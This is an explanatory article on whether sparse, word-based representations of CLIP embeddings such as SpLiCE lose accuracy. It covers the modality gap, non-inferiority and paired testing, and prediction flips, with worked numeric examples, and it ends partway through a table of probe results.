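# Can vision-language models be given interpretable sparse representations without losing performance?

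## What is a sparse representation of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together, usually by turning both into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program can compare. The best-known one is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Developers have since used its vectors for image search, classification, captioning and image generation. Each vector contains several hundred numbers, none with an evident meaning of its own. Researchers have therefore tried to rewrite each vector as a short list of weighted concepts, such as "dog" and "grass", and some of them argue that the list works as well as the original vector. The list is called a sparse representation because nearly all of the thousands of available concepts have a weight of zero.

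### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To cover as many subjects as possible, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article names from the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

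The model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and CLIP then rescales the result to length one. This vector is the embedding of the image or text. It has 512 to 1,024 coordinates, depending on the version of CLIP, and it is dense, meaning that nearly all of them are non-zero.

CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

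In training, the model receives a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, over a billion combinations. The training loss rewards high similarity for the true pairs and low similarity for all the mismatched ones. For image number $i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i \cdot y_j / \tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the image, $y_i$ the embedding of its own text, and the sum runs over all texts in the batch. A mirror-image term asks for the right image given each text. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that the model learns along the way, and it ends up at 1/100. At that setting a lead of only 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favour of a text by about 2.7, so small errors in an embedding can matter.

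### Classification, retrieval and probes

Zero-shot classification means sorting images into classes without training on the task. The user writes a short text for each class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a dog", and embeds each one. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

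CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording of the class texts. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting the class name in the template instead of using it alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates. Comparisons between a sparse representation and CLIP have to use the same wording for both, because differences this large can hide a loss of accuracy or be mistaken for one.

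Image-text retrieval uses the same similarities to rank images for a given caption, or captions for a given image. The usual score is the share of queries for which a correct item comes first. On 5,000 test images from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Radford and colleagues report 58.4% for finding a caption from an image and 37.8% for finding an image from a caption. Retrieval requires more precise embeddings than most classification because the system has to distinguish between images of the same class, such as two photographs of dogs on grass.

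A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's vectors to find out what information they contain. Unlike zero-shot classification, it needs labelled examples. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 76.2% zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe, and on most of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot classification trailed the probe by 10 to 25 points. CLIP's vectors evidently contain a good deal of information that isn't picked up by comparing them with class names. A sparse version could therefore keep zero-shot accuracy but lose information that a probe would have found, or the reverse.

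For the CLIP models built on the Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, Radford and colleagues trained these probes on the features just before the final projection, not on the embedding itself. Evaluating a sparse rewriting of the embedding therefore requires training a new probe on the original dense embedding for comparison.

### Why the coordinates are hard to read

CLIP's loss depends on the image and text embeddings only through their similarities. Rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but not their similarities, so the loss is the same whether "dog" is stored in coordinate 217 or spread across all coordinates.

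Individual neurons in many networks, not only CLIP, are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers have turned from neurons to directions, because models sometimes encode a recognisable concept as a direction in the whole space or as a curved surface of few dimensions. The common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a model representing more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions almost at right angles to one another. The less often concepts occur, the more of them fit into the same space, though with some interference between them.

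*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the last layer of a CLIP image encoder into pairs of one neuron and one attention head. These pairs are finer units than neurons, but the paper finds that they are still polysemantic. It also cites earlier evidence that CLIP encodes concepts additively, which would mean that the embedding of a dog on a lawn is roughly a "dog" direction plus a "grass" direction. If so, a natural way to make the embedding readable is to find these directions and state how much of each one it contains.

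### Dictionary, code and remainder

The methods all share one equation:

$$z = Da + r$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, and $D$ is the dictionary, a set of vectors called atoms, one for each concept. The sparse code $a$ lists the weights on those atoms for this input, most of them zero. The product $Da$ is the weighted sum of the atoms. It is called the reconstruction, and it is a dense vector like $z$. The remainder $r$ is the difference between $z$ and the reconstruction.

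The number of non-zero weights in the code, written L0, is the number of active concepts, not the size of the dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a dictionary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases, but typically only 5 to 20 are active for one image. A dictionary can also consist of learned atoms. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain 4,096 atoms from the embeddings of SigLIP2, a later CLIP-style model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns both the dictionary and the rule for choosing the weights. Learned atoms have no names, so someone has to work out what each one stands for.

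With more atoms than dimensions, many different codes can rebuild the same embedding. Requiring that only a few concepts be active narrows the choice, but it also makes the remainder larger. Researchers often measure the fit by R², the share of the variation among embeddings that the reconstructions account for. Papadimitriou and colleagues plot R² against the number of active concepts for each method they try. A high R² means that the remainder is small on average, but even a small remainder may matter for the task.

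### An example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the dictionary had two atoms, "dog" at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1). An image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has to be assigned to one of two classes. The text for class A, which might be "a dog on a lawn", has the embedding (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the atoms. The text for class B has the embedding (0.98, 0.20), close to the "dog" atom.

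| Vector for the image | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding (0.8, 0.6) | 0.99 | 0.90 | A |
| One active concept, "dog", rescaled to (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.98 | B |
| Two active concepts, "dog" and "grass" | 0.99 | 0.90 | A |

The one-concept code keeps the larger weight, as any sensible method would, and the prediction flips. The second concept restores it.

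Because similarity is a dot product, each dense score is the sum of a part from the reconstruction and a part from the remainder. Before rescaling, the reconstruction is (0.8, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.6). The reconstruction contributes 0.568 to the score for class A and 0.784 to the score for class B, while the remainder contributes 0.426 and 0.120. The error comes from dropping the remainder, which gave class A its lead.

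If we replace class A with a class C at (0.20, 0.98), close to "grass" alone, the dense embedding scores B at 0.90 and C at 0.75, and the one-concept code scores them at 0.98 and 0.20. The image, the code and the remainder are unchanged, but B now scores highest even without "grass" because the classes are further apart. The accuracy a sparse code loses therefore depends on the task as well as the code, and a test with coarse classes can miss a loss that would show up with finer ones.

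In this toy example, the two atoms are at right angles and span the plane, so two active concepts leave no remainder. Approximating a real embedding in 512 dimensions with ten or twenty concepts nearly always leaves a remainder.

### Why short lists without minus signs

Most of these methods allow only a few active concepts and no negative weights. To justify the small number, Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work in which users understood explanations best when they contained fewer than 32 concepts, and linguistic studies in which participants described objects with up to 20 properties. They argue against negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. "Night" might pass for minus "day", but it's hard to say what minus "tiger" means, and a reader would learn little from finding it in a description of a kitchen. They add that even when a word has an antonym, the two are not negatives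 of each other in CLIP's space. These are good reasons to think that people can understand a short list of positively weighted concepts, but they don't show whether the list accurately describes the embedding.

If weights cannot be negative, sums of atoms can only represent embeddings in the region between the atoms. In the example above, no positive combination of "dog" and "grass" comes close to an embedding at (−0.8, −0.6). This limitation would be minor if the atoms surrounded the embeddings on all sides, but word atoms do not surround image embeddings in this way.

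### The modality gap

CLIP embeds a photograph of a dog some distance from the text "a photo of a dog", even though its training pulls the two together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 MSCOCO images and their captions and found that images and texts occupy two completely separate regions, each a narrow cone. They define the modality gap as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. In CLIP, the gap has a length of 0.82. This is large for embeddings on a sphere of radius one, where two vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

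According to Liang and colleagues, the gap exists before training because each randomly initialised encoder confines its outputs to its own cone, and the contrastive loss then preserves the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the temperature, mismatched pairs, too little training and information bias in the training data.

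CLIP classifies well despite the gap. This is possible because zero-shot classification compares one image with several texts. A shift common to all the texts adds the same amount to every class score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) finds that the main part of the gap is close to a single shift of this kind, and that its effect depends on how one computes the answer from the embeddings. The evidence on whether the gap affects performance is mixed. Liang and colleagues improved some zero-shot results by changing the size of the gap, while *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) concludes from recent work that the effect is weak at most.

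The gap is a practical obstacle for sparse codes because a positive combination of word embeddings stays in or near the text cone, while the image embedding it should rebuild lies in the image cone. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each atom. They compute the code from these centred vectors and then add the image average back. Their reconstruction thus includes a dense vector, the image average, that is missing from the list of active concepts. This vector is the same for every image, so it carries no information about how images differ.

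The gap also appears in learned dictionaries, in a different form. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four vision-language models and found that almost every atom was active only for images or only for texts. An image and its caption can therefore have codes that share almost no active concepts, even when their reconstructions are similar. So comparing the codes directly can give a different result from comparing the reconstructions.

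Both of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they convert a trained model's embeddings into sparse codes without changing its weights. Natively sparse methods, such as the one in *Sparse CLIP* (2026), instead train the model from the start to produce sparse codes, so there are no dense embeddings to reconstruct.

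## What does a claim of no cost assert, and what would refute it?

The abstract of the first version of SpLiCE, posted in February 2024, described its sparse codes as "maintaining equivalent downstream performance". In the November 2024 revision, Bhalla and colleagues changed this to "maintaining high downstream performance". They weakened other passages too. The first version concluded that interpretability "does not come at a cost to downstream performance", although its list of contributions mentioned "minimal loss". The revision described an adjustable tradeoff in which users decide "the loss in performance they are willing to incur". Bhalla and colleagues give no reason for the change.

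The February wording, "equivalent", is a comparison with the dense embedding, so a measured difference between the two can refute it. The November wording, "high", doesn't depend on that comparison. If CLIP scores 90% on some task, a sparse code that loses five points still has high performance. This makes the November wording safer, but less useful to anyone deciding whether to switch to the sparse code. The February wording is the one worth testing, but it doesn't specify how the code is used, on which tasks, with how many active concepts, or how large a difference still counts as none.

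### What "free" can mean

A developer can leave CLIP as it is, classify with the dense embedding and print the active concepts beside each prediction. Accuracy then stays the same because the predictions don't depend on the sparse code, but the printed concepts may not account for the predictions. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this with a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone. They call an explanation completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output for every input. They also want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, since it represents the mental calculation a reader makes to get from the concepts to the prediction.

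Zero-shot classification has a simple surrogate of this kind. Let $t$ be the embedding of a class text, $\mu$ the image average that SpLiCE adds back, $d_k$ the atoms and $a_k$ their weights after rescaling. The score of the class is then proportional to

$$t \cdot \mu + \sum_k a_k \, (t \cdot d_k)$$

Each active concept contributes its weight times its similarity to the class text, and a reader can add up the contributions. The term with $\mu$ depends on the class but not on the image.

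Bhalla and colleagues present SpLiCE as a drop-in replacement for CLIP's embeddings, so the user discards the dense embedding and predicts from the sparse version. Accuracy can fall when this happens, and the claim at issue is that it doesn't. The sparse version makes the same predictions whether it serves as a surrogate or a replacement, but a replacement has to match the correct labels about as often as the dense model does, whereas an explanation has to match the dense model's own predictions, including its mistakes.

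How to interpret an accuracy result depends on whether the user also retrains whatever comes after the code. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that a classifier trained on random, meaningless "concepts" can still reach competitive accuracy, because it can learn to undo the projection and recover the original activations. Good accuracy from a retrained classifier is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, though it is still fair evidence about accuracy.

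For a natively sparse model, such as the one in *Sparse CLIP*, "no cost" has to mean that the model performs as well as a dense one trained on the same data with the same effort.

### Cost is a function of two things

For a post hoc replacement, the cost on task $T$ with $k$ active concepts is

$$C(T, k) = A_{\text{dense}}(T) - A_{\text{sparse}}(T, k)$$

where $A$ is accuracy, or recall in the case of retrieval, on the same test items and with the same class texts. A positive cost is a loss. SpLiCE fixes a penalty on the weights instead of the number of concepts, so there $k$ varies from image to image and the natural figure to quote is its average.

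"No cost" means little until it is clear which values of $T$ and $k$ it covers. The claim is close to trivial at *some* sparsity. With 512 independent atoms and weights of either sign, a code can rebuild any 512-dimensional embedding exactly, and so without losing performance, but the list of atoms may be too long for anyone to read. The claim is also easy to satisfy on *some* task, such as choosing between "dog" and "grass" in the two-dimensional example.

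A claim of no performance loss is informative when it covers every task in a named set and the representation uses few enough concepts for people to read. Bhalla and colleagues recommend roughly 10 to 30 concepts, so that is the fair range for testing SpLiCE. The loss can differ between tasks even within one dataset. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they report that codes of about 5 to 20 active concepts lower zero-shot accuracy from 0.98 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.91 to 0.88 for glasses.

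| Version of the claim | What refutes it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| No cost on some task at some sparsity | Practically nothing | Losses on any number of other tasks |
| No cost on one named task at 10 to 30 active concepts | A replicated loss on that task in that range | A loss at 3 concepts, or on another task |
| No cost on every task in a named set at 10 to 30 | A replicated loss on a single task, such as retrieval | A loss on a task outside the set |
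| No cost on average over the set at 10 to 30 | A loss in the average | A loss on one task that gains elsewhere offset |
| Same behaviour as the dense model at 10 to 30 | Changed predictions, even at equal accuracy | Changes no more frequent than between two runs of the dense model |

A loss must be replicated to refute the claim because a single significant result could be due to chance. Testing twenty tasks at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one significant difference even if none is real. A loss that reappears on new images, or with another version of CLIP, is much harder to dismiss. Evidence for the claim has to meet the same standard as evidence against it. For example, finding no loss with 300 active concepts doesn't support a claim about 20.

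### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two methods were equally accurate. Unsurprising data can mean that the methods are equally accurate or that the test set was too small to show a difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to statistics for engineers, warns against reading a nonsignificant result as evidence of equivalence, and *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) makes the same point about comparing classifiers. If researchers do read it that way, testing fewer images makes them more likely to conclude that there is no loss, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant one.

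Large test sets bring the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of how well language models can report on their own computation, uses more than eleven thousand paired trials and notes that, at that size, an effect far too small to matter still counts as significant. In an ordinary significance test on 50,000 ImageNet images, a loss that no user would notice could likewise "refute" the claim that a sparse code preserves performance.

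The remedy is to decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. This limit is the non-inferiority margin, $m$. The null hypothesis is then that the new method is worse by more than $m$, and rejecting it requires evidence that any loss is smaller than that. *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains this reversal of the usual null hypothesis for classifiers.

$$H_0: C(T,k) \ge m \qquad H_1: C(T,k) < m$$

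In practice, researchers test for non-inferiority by computing a 95% confidence interval for the cost and checking that its upper end lies below $m$. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between $-m$ and $m$. A claim of "equivalent performance", taken literally, therefore needs the two-sided test, while a claim of "no cost" needs only non-inferiority because it allows for a gain.

There is no agreed margin within which a sparse code's performance counts as unchanged. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) uses one percentage point in either direction for compressed image classifiers, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) treats differences of up to two points as negligible for compressed language models. CLIP's text template alone added 1.3 points to its ImageNet accuracy. A one-point loss is a larger relative increase in errors when accuracy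 is high. On the CelebA gender task, where CLIP is right 98% of the time, it increases errors by half.

Researchers who would rather not defend a margin can instead report the smallest margin at which their data would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. Readers can then compare that number with the loss they could accept.

### A worked example

Suppose someone tests a dense embedding and its sparse version on the same 50,000 images, with these invented results:

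| | Sparse correct | Sparse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense correct | 25,900 | 1,600 | 27,500 |
| Dense wrong | 1,400 | 21,100 | 22,500 |
| Total | 27,300 | 22,700 | 50,000 |

The dense version is right on 55.0% of the images and the sparse version on 54.6%, so the cost is 0.4 points. It comes entirely from the 3,000 images on which only one of the two is right. With $b = 1{,}600$ lost answers, $c = 1{,}400$ gained answers and $n = 50{,}000$ images, the standard error of the cost is

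$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2} \approx 0.0011$$

or 0.11 points. The cost is more than three and a half standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. So the loss is real, and it is also smaller than one point. "The sparse code is less accurate" and "the sparse code is non-inferior at a margin of one point" are both true, which is why a report that gives only a p-value can mislead in either direction. With a margin of half a point the result would be undecided, since the interval extends to both sides of it. The smallest margin these data would pass, at the usual 5% level for a one-sided test, is about 0.58 points.

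Now suppose the person had treated the two accuracies as if they came from two separate samples of images. The standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.550 \times 0.450}{n} + \frac{0.546 \times 0.454}{n}} \approx 0.0031$$

or 0.31 points, nearly three times as large. The interval would run from about −0.2 to just over 1.0. This unpaired comparison misses the loss, and it also narrowly fails to show non-inferiority at one point. The paired version does better because it uses the fact that the same images were easy or hard for both methods. A reader can't reconstruct it from two published accuracies, however. It takes the count of images on which the methods differed, which costs the authors almost nothing to report.

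With 1,000 images and the same rates, the sparse version would lose 32 correct answers and gain 28. The net loss would still be 0.4 points, but the paired interval would run from about −1.1 to 1.9. A paper could then truthfully report no significant difference even though its data are compatible with a loss of almost two points.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. That is enough for SpLiCE with a given vocabulary and penalty, which involves no training. A sparse autoencoder gives a somewhat different dictionary each time it is trained, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats such retraining as a second level of uncertainty on top of the test items. A no-cost claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs, because a single run supports a claim only about the dictionary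 it produced.

### Equal accuracy, different predictions

In the invented example, the sparse version changed 3,000 answers, or 6% of the images, from right to wrong or wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If 1,500 answers had changed in each direction, accuracy would have stayed the same. In their main results, Bhalla and colleagues report accuracy, retrieval and the cosine similarity between reconstructions and embeddings, but not how many predictions changed. Researchers who study compression have counted changed predictions, mostly in language models.

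Dutta and colleagues compared large language models with copies stored at lower numerical precision, a technique called quantization. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most two points. Yet in all but the most conservative scheme, many answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips. They found the same pattern when they removed weights or whole layers.

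Gains and losses nearly cancel even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the top answer's lead over the runner-up, which tends to be smaller when a model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one 4-bit version of Llama2-13b changed 8.7% of the original model's correct answers and 16.9% of its incorrect ones. With four options, about a third of the changed wrong answers would become correct by chance, and the actual share is typically higher.

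The same reasoning applies to sparse codes. If CLIP prefers class A to class B, its lead is $z \cdot (t_A - t_B)$. Dropping the remainder reverses the order when

$$r \cdot (t_A - t_B) > z \cdot (t_A - t_B)$$

This is what happened in the two-dimensional example. Images with a small lead are the ones at risk.

Rane provides the closest parallel among image classifiers. He converted ImageNet networks to 8-bit arithmetic and compared every decision with the original's on 7,854 images from twenty ImageNet classes. One converted version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.51 to a gain of 0.22, so this version passes an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point. But it changed 4.07% of all decisions, or about 320. By subtraction, around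 a hundred of these went from one wrong class to another, which does not affect accuracy. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but his controls are good. Rerunning the original changed no decisions, and neither did any of the 34 conversions that kept full precision.

Counts like these depend on the definition. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would raise their figures by another 20 to 40%. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), on shrinking a small decision model, counts every change in the top option. For a sparse code meant to explain CLIP, the broader count is the right one, because a description that leads to "wolf" doesn't explain why CLIP answered "fox", even if the animal is a coyote. The usual formula is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

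$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c s_{\text{dense}}(x,c) = \arg\max_c s_{\text{sparse}}(x,c)\right]$$

Here $s(x,c)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$. The calculation needs no labels, so researchers can run it on any collection of images. Kumar and Ahuja object that it depends only on the winning class and misses errors in the other scores. A finer measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of changed token choices was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This result might not hold for sparse codes, because the compression methods in her study reduced the top token's lead about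 as often as they increased it, whereas a dictionary with no word for a species of duck may err in the same direction on every picture of that species.

Losses of that kind are concentrated in particular classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each of several levels of pruning. Pruning sets a share of a network's weights to zero, which makes the network sparse but not its representation of an image. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. Most of the 170 are real effects, since about 50 classes would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and storing the weights in half precision, which barely affects accuracy,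 gave 58.

Their count of changed images is less convincing. The most common prediction across the 30 networks changed for 2,193 images after pruning, but it also changed for 2,019 after the nearly harmless half-precision step, so most of the 2,193 changes may have little to do with pruning. A study of sparse codes would need a similar baseline, such as the disagreement between two dictionaries trained in the same way.

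How much disagreement matters depends on what the sparse version is for. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might suffice when the benchmark closely matches the intended use, and someone choosing a classifier from scratch has no reason to prefer CLIP's mistakes to another model's. Disagreement matters more to a team that has already tested a system built on CLIP and wants to swap in sparse codes without retesting, or to an auditor who reads the codes to learn how the dense model decides. If 6% of the predictions differ, the codes misrepresent the dense model's decisions on at least those images.

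## Can a few words replace a CLIP embedding without losing accuracy?

SpLiCE is the simplest method for testing whether a sparse representation can replace a CLIP embedding without losing accuracy, because its dictionary is made of words and it requires no training. CLIP's text encoder supplies the dictionary and a standard optimisation routine chooses the weights, so any drop in accuracy can't be due to a badly trained network.

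### From an image to a list of words

Bhalla and colleagues take their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. After filtering out captions with unsafe content, they keep the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They remove near-synonyms by pruning the list until no two entries have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop any phrase whose embedding is that close to the average of its two words' embeddings, since the separate words can already represent it. None of these steps depends on a particular task, so the same vocabulary can be used for every dataset.

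To deal with the modality gap, they subtract the average image embedding, computed on the MSCOCO training images, from the image embedding $z$, and the average atom from each atom. They then rescale all the resulting vectors to length one. The centred and rescaled image embedding is $\tilde z$.

Ideally they would then find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum comes close enough to $\tilde z$. Searching through all subsets of 15,000 words is hopeless, so they solve an easier problem known as the lasso:

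$$\min_{a \ge 0} \; \lVert Da - \tilde z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k a_k$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total weight, with a strength set by $\lambda$. At the solution, every active word has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the remainder, and every other word has a dot product of at most $\lambda$. A word is therefore active only if it explains enough of what the other words leave unexplained. With $\lambda$ at about 0.2 to 0.3, Bhalla and colleagues get 5 to 20 active concepts on most datasets.

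The penalty also shrinks the weights of the words that remain. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the embedding was (0.8, 0.6) and the atoms "dog" and "grass" were at right angles, so the lasso subtracts $\lambda$ from each coordinate. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the weights are 0.55 and 0.35, and at $\lambda = 0.65$ they are 0.15 and 0, so "grass" disappears. At the lower penalty, the weight of "dog" is 1.57 times that of "grass", up from 1.33. Rescaling the sum to length one doesn't change this ratio, so the minor contents of an image tend to come out weaker than they were in the original embedding.

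To build a replacement for CLIP's embedding, they rescale $Da$ to length one, add the image average $\mu$ and rescale again. Even a perfect code would not return the original embedding exactly. If $n$ is the length of $z - \mu$, a perfect code gives $z - (1-n)\mu$, up to scale. The average cosine similarity between two MSCOCO images is about 0.3, which puts $n$ near 0.84, so about a sixth of the image average is lost. This hardly changes the cosine similarity with the original, but it can change a few predictions, for better or worse, because some class texts are closer to the image average than others.

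### When should such a list exist?

Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which a short list of words could rebuild an embedding exactly. They imagine that every image or text arises from a list $\omega$ of concept amounts, none negative, plus everything else, $\epsilon$. For an image, $\epsilon$ includes camera orientation and lighting. For a text, it includes the choice between synonyms. The conditions are:

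1. Only a few of the concept amounts in $\omega$ are above zero.
2. CLIP's embedding depends on $\omega$ and ignores $\epsilon$.
3. The embedding is a linear function of $\omega$.
4. An image and a text with the same $\omega$ have the same embedding.

The proof also uses a fifth condition, that the text vector for each concept is the embedding of its word. By linearity, an image embedding is a sum of one "image vector" per concept, each multiplied by the concept's amount. The fourth condition lets us replace each image vector with the matching text vector, which is a word embedding by the fifth condition. Only a few of these word embeddings are needed, by the first condition.

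Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, and centring fixes this only on average. It gives the image and text embeddings the same mean, but the embeddings of an image and its caption can still differ.

They consider linearity the most critical condition and test it with collages. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embed the collage and both originals, and look for the weighted sum of the original embeddings that best matches the collage's embedding. For texts, they join two captions.

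| Source of the pairs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine similarity of the sum to the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

They read the weights, which are all fairly close to one half, as preliminary evidence that CLIP averages its inputs. The cosine similarities are more informative. If the weights are a least-squares fit, a cosine of 0.76 means that the two originals account for 0.76², or 58%, of the squared length of the collage's embedding. Two unrelated images with the typical similarity of 0.3 would reach a cosine of only about 0.37. The other 42% is unexplained, although some of it may reflect the collage's odd layout. The test also builds image embeddings from other image embeddings, so it doesn't show whether they can be built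 from words.

### Zero-shot accuracy

Bhalla and colleagues ran most of their experiments on an OpenCLIP model, an open reproduction of CLIP, with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller image encoders. They report zero-shot accuracy at 20 to 35 active concepts on four datasets: Caltech101 (about a hundred object categories), SUN397 (397 kinds of scene), STL10 (ten common animals and vehicles), and VOC2007 (twenty everyday object classes).

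| Dataset | Dense CLIP (their own run) | SpLiCE, 20–35 active concepts | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 9 |

The SpLiCE paper calls the drop in accuracy minor, which is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but on VOC2007 the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%, and on Caltech101 it rises from 10% to 14%. The right comparison is with the model whose embeddings SpLiCE rewrote, which scored 0.92 on VOC2007. The paper's table also lists the accuracies OpenAI published for its own CLIP, and SpLiCE appears to lose nothing on VOC2007 when compared with the 0.83 listed there.

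The accuracies are given to two decimals, so the drop in accuracy on SUN397 could be anywhere from zero to two percentage points, and the change on STL10 could be a gain or a loss of up to one point. Even these two good results therefore don't establish non-inferiority at a one-point margin. They also use slightly more active concepts than the recommended 10 to 30.

They plot accuracy against the number of active concepts on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MIT States (objects in various states, such as "ripe tomato"). They conclude that the word dictionary closely approximates CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, though ImageNet is harder. Many ImageNet classes are animal species or breeds that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". Accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the dictionary.

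The improvement from adding class names doesn't show that general words suffice. Suppose the dictionary contained only the 1,000 class names and the code could have only one active concept. The lasso would pick the class name most similar to the dense embedding (after centring), which is almost exactly what CLIP does in zero-shot classification. Accuracy would be close to CLIP's, and the explanation for calling a bird a red-breasted merganser would be "red-breasted merganser". With class names in the dictionary, the dense embedding thus determines the class before the code is written. Adding them may be sensible in practice, but it makes the dictionary task-specific.

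To some extent this happens even without adding anything, because the ten classes of STL10 have names like "bird", "car" and "ship", which any list of 10,000 common caption words is bound to contain. That may be why STL10 shows no loss, but VOC2007 loses the most even though its classes are just as ordinary ("bicycle", "sheep", "sofa"). Photographs in VOC2007 often contain several objects, and accuracy may fall because the lasso weakens or drops the smaller ones, as it did with "grass" above. Bhalla and colleagues don't examine the loss.

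Three other dictionaries of the same size served as comparisons for the words. One consisted of 15,000 random directions. The other two were learned from MSCOCO, one from image embeddings and one from text embeddings, by an algorithm that adjusts the dictionary and the weights together to reconstruct the embeddings as closely as possible. The words clearly beat these alternatives in zero-shot classification, but reconstructions from words often had no higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than reconstructions from random directions. On CIFAR-100, halving the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 5,000 lowered accuracy but left cosine similarity unchanged, and 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions did as well as 10,000 from LAION on both measures. Replacing the vocabulary with a concept list written by a language model made both worse.

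A user who wants to classify images should therefore ignore the cosine similarity and look at the accuracy. A good result on one task is also weak evidence about another, because the words don't preserve the whole embedding.

### The probes are too good

Bhalla and colleagues also trained one probe on dense embeddings and tested it on SpLiCE's reconstructions, then trained and tested another on SpLiCE's output.

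| | Active concepts | Trained on SpLiCE | Trained on dense CLIP, tested on SpLiCE | Dense CLIP throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | 6 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | 23 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
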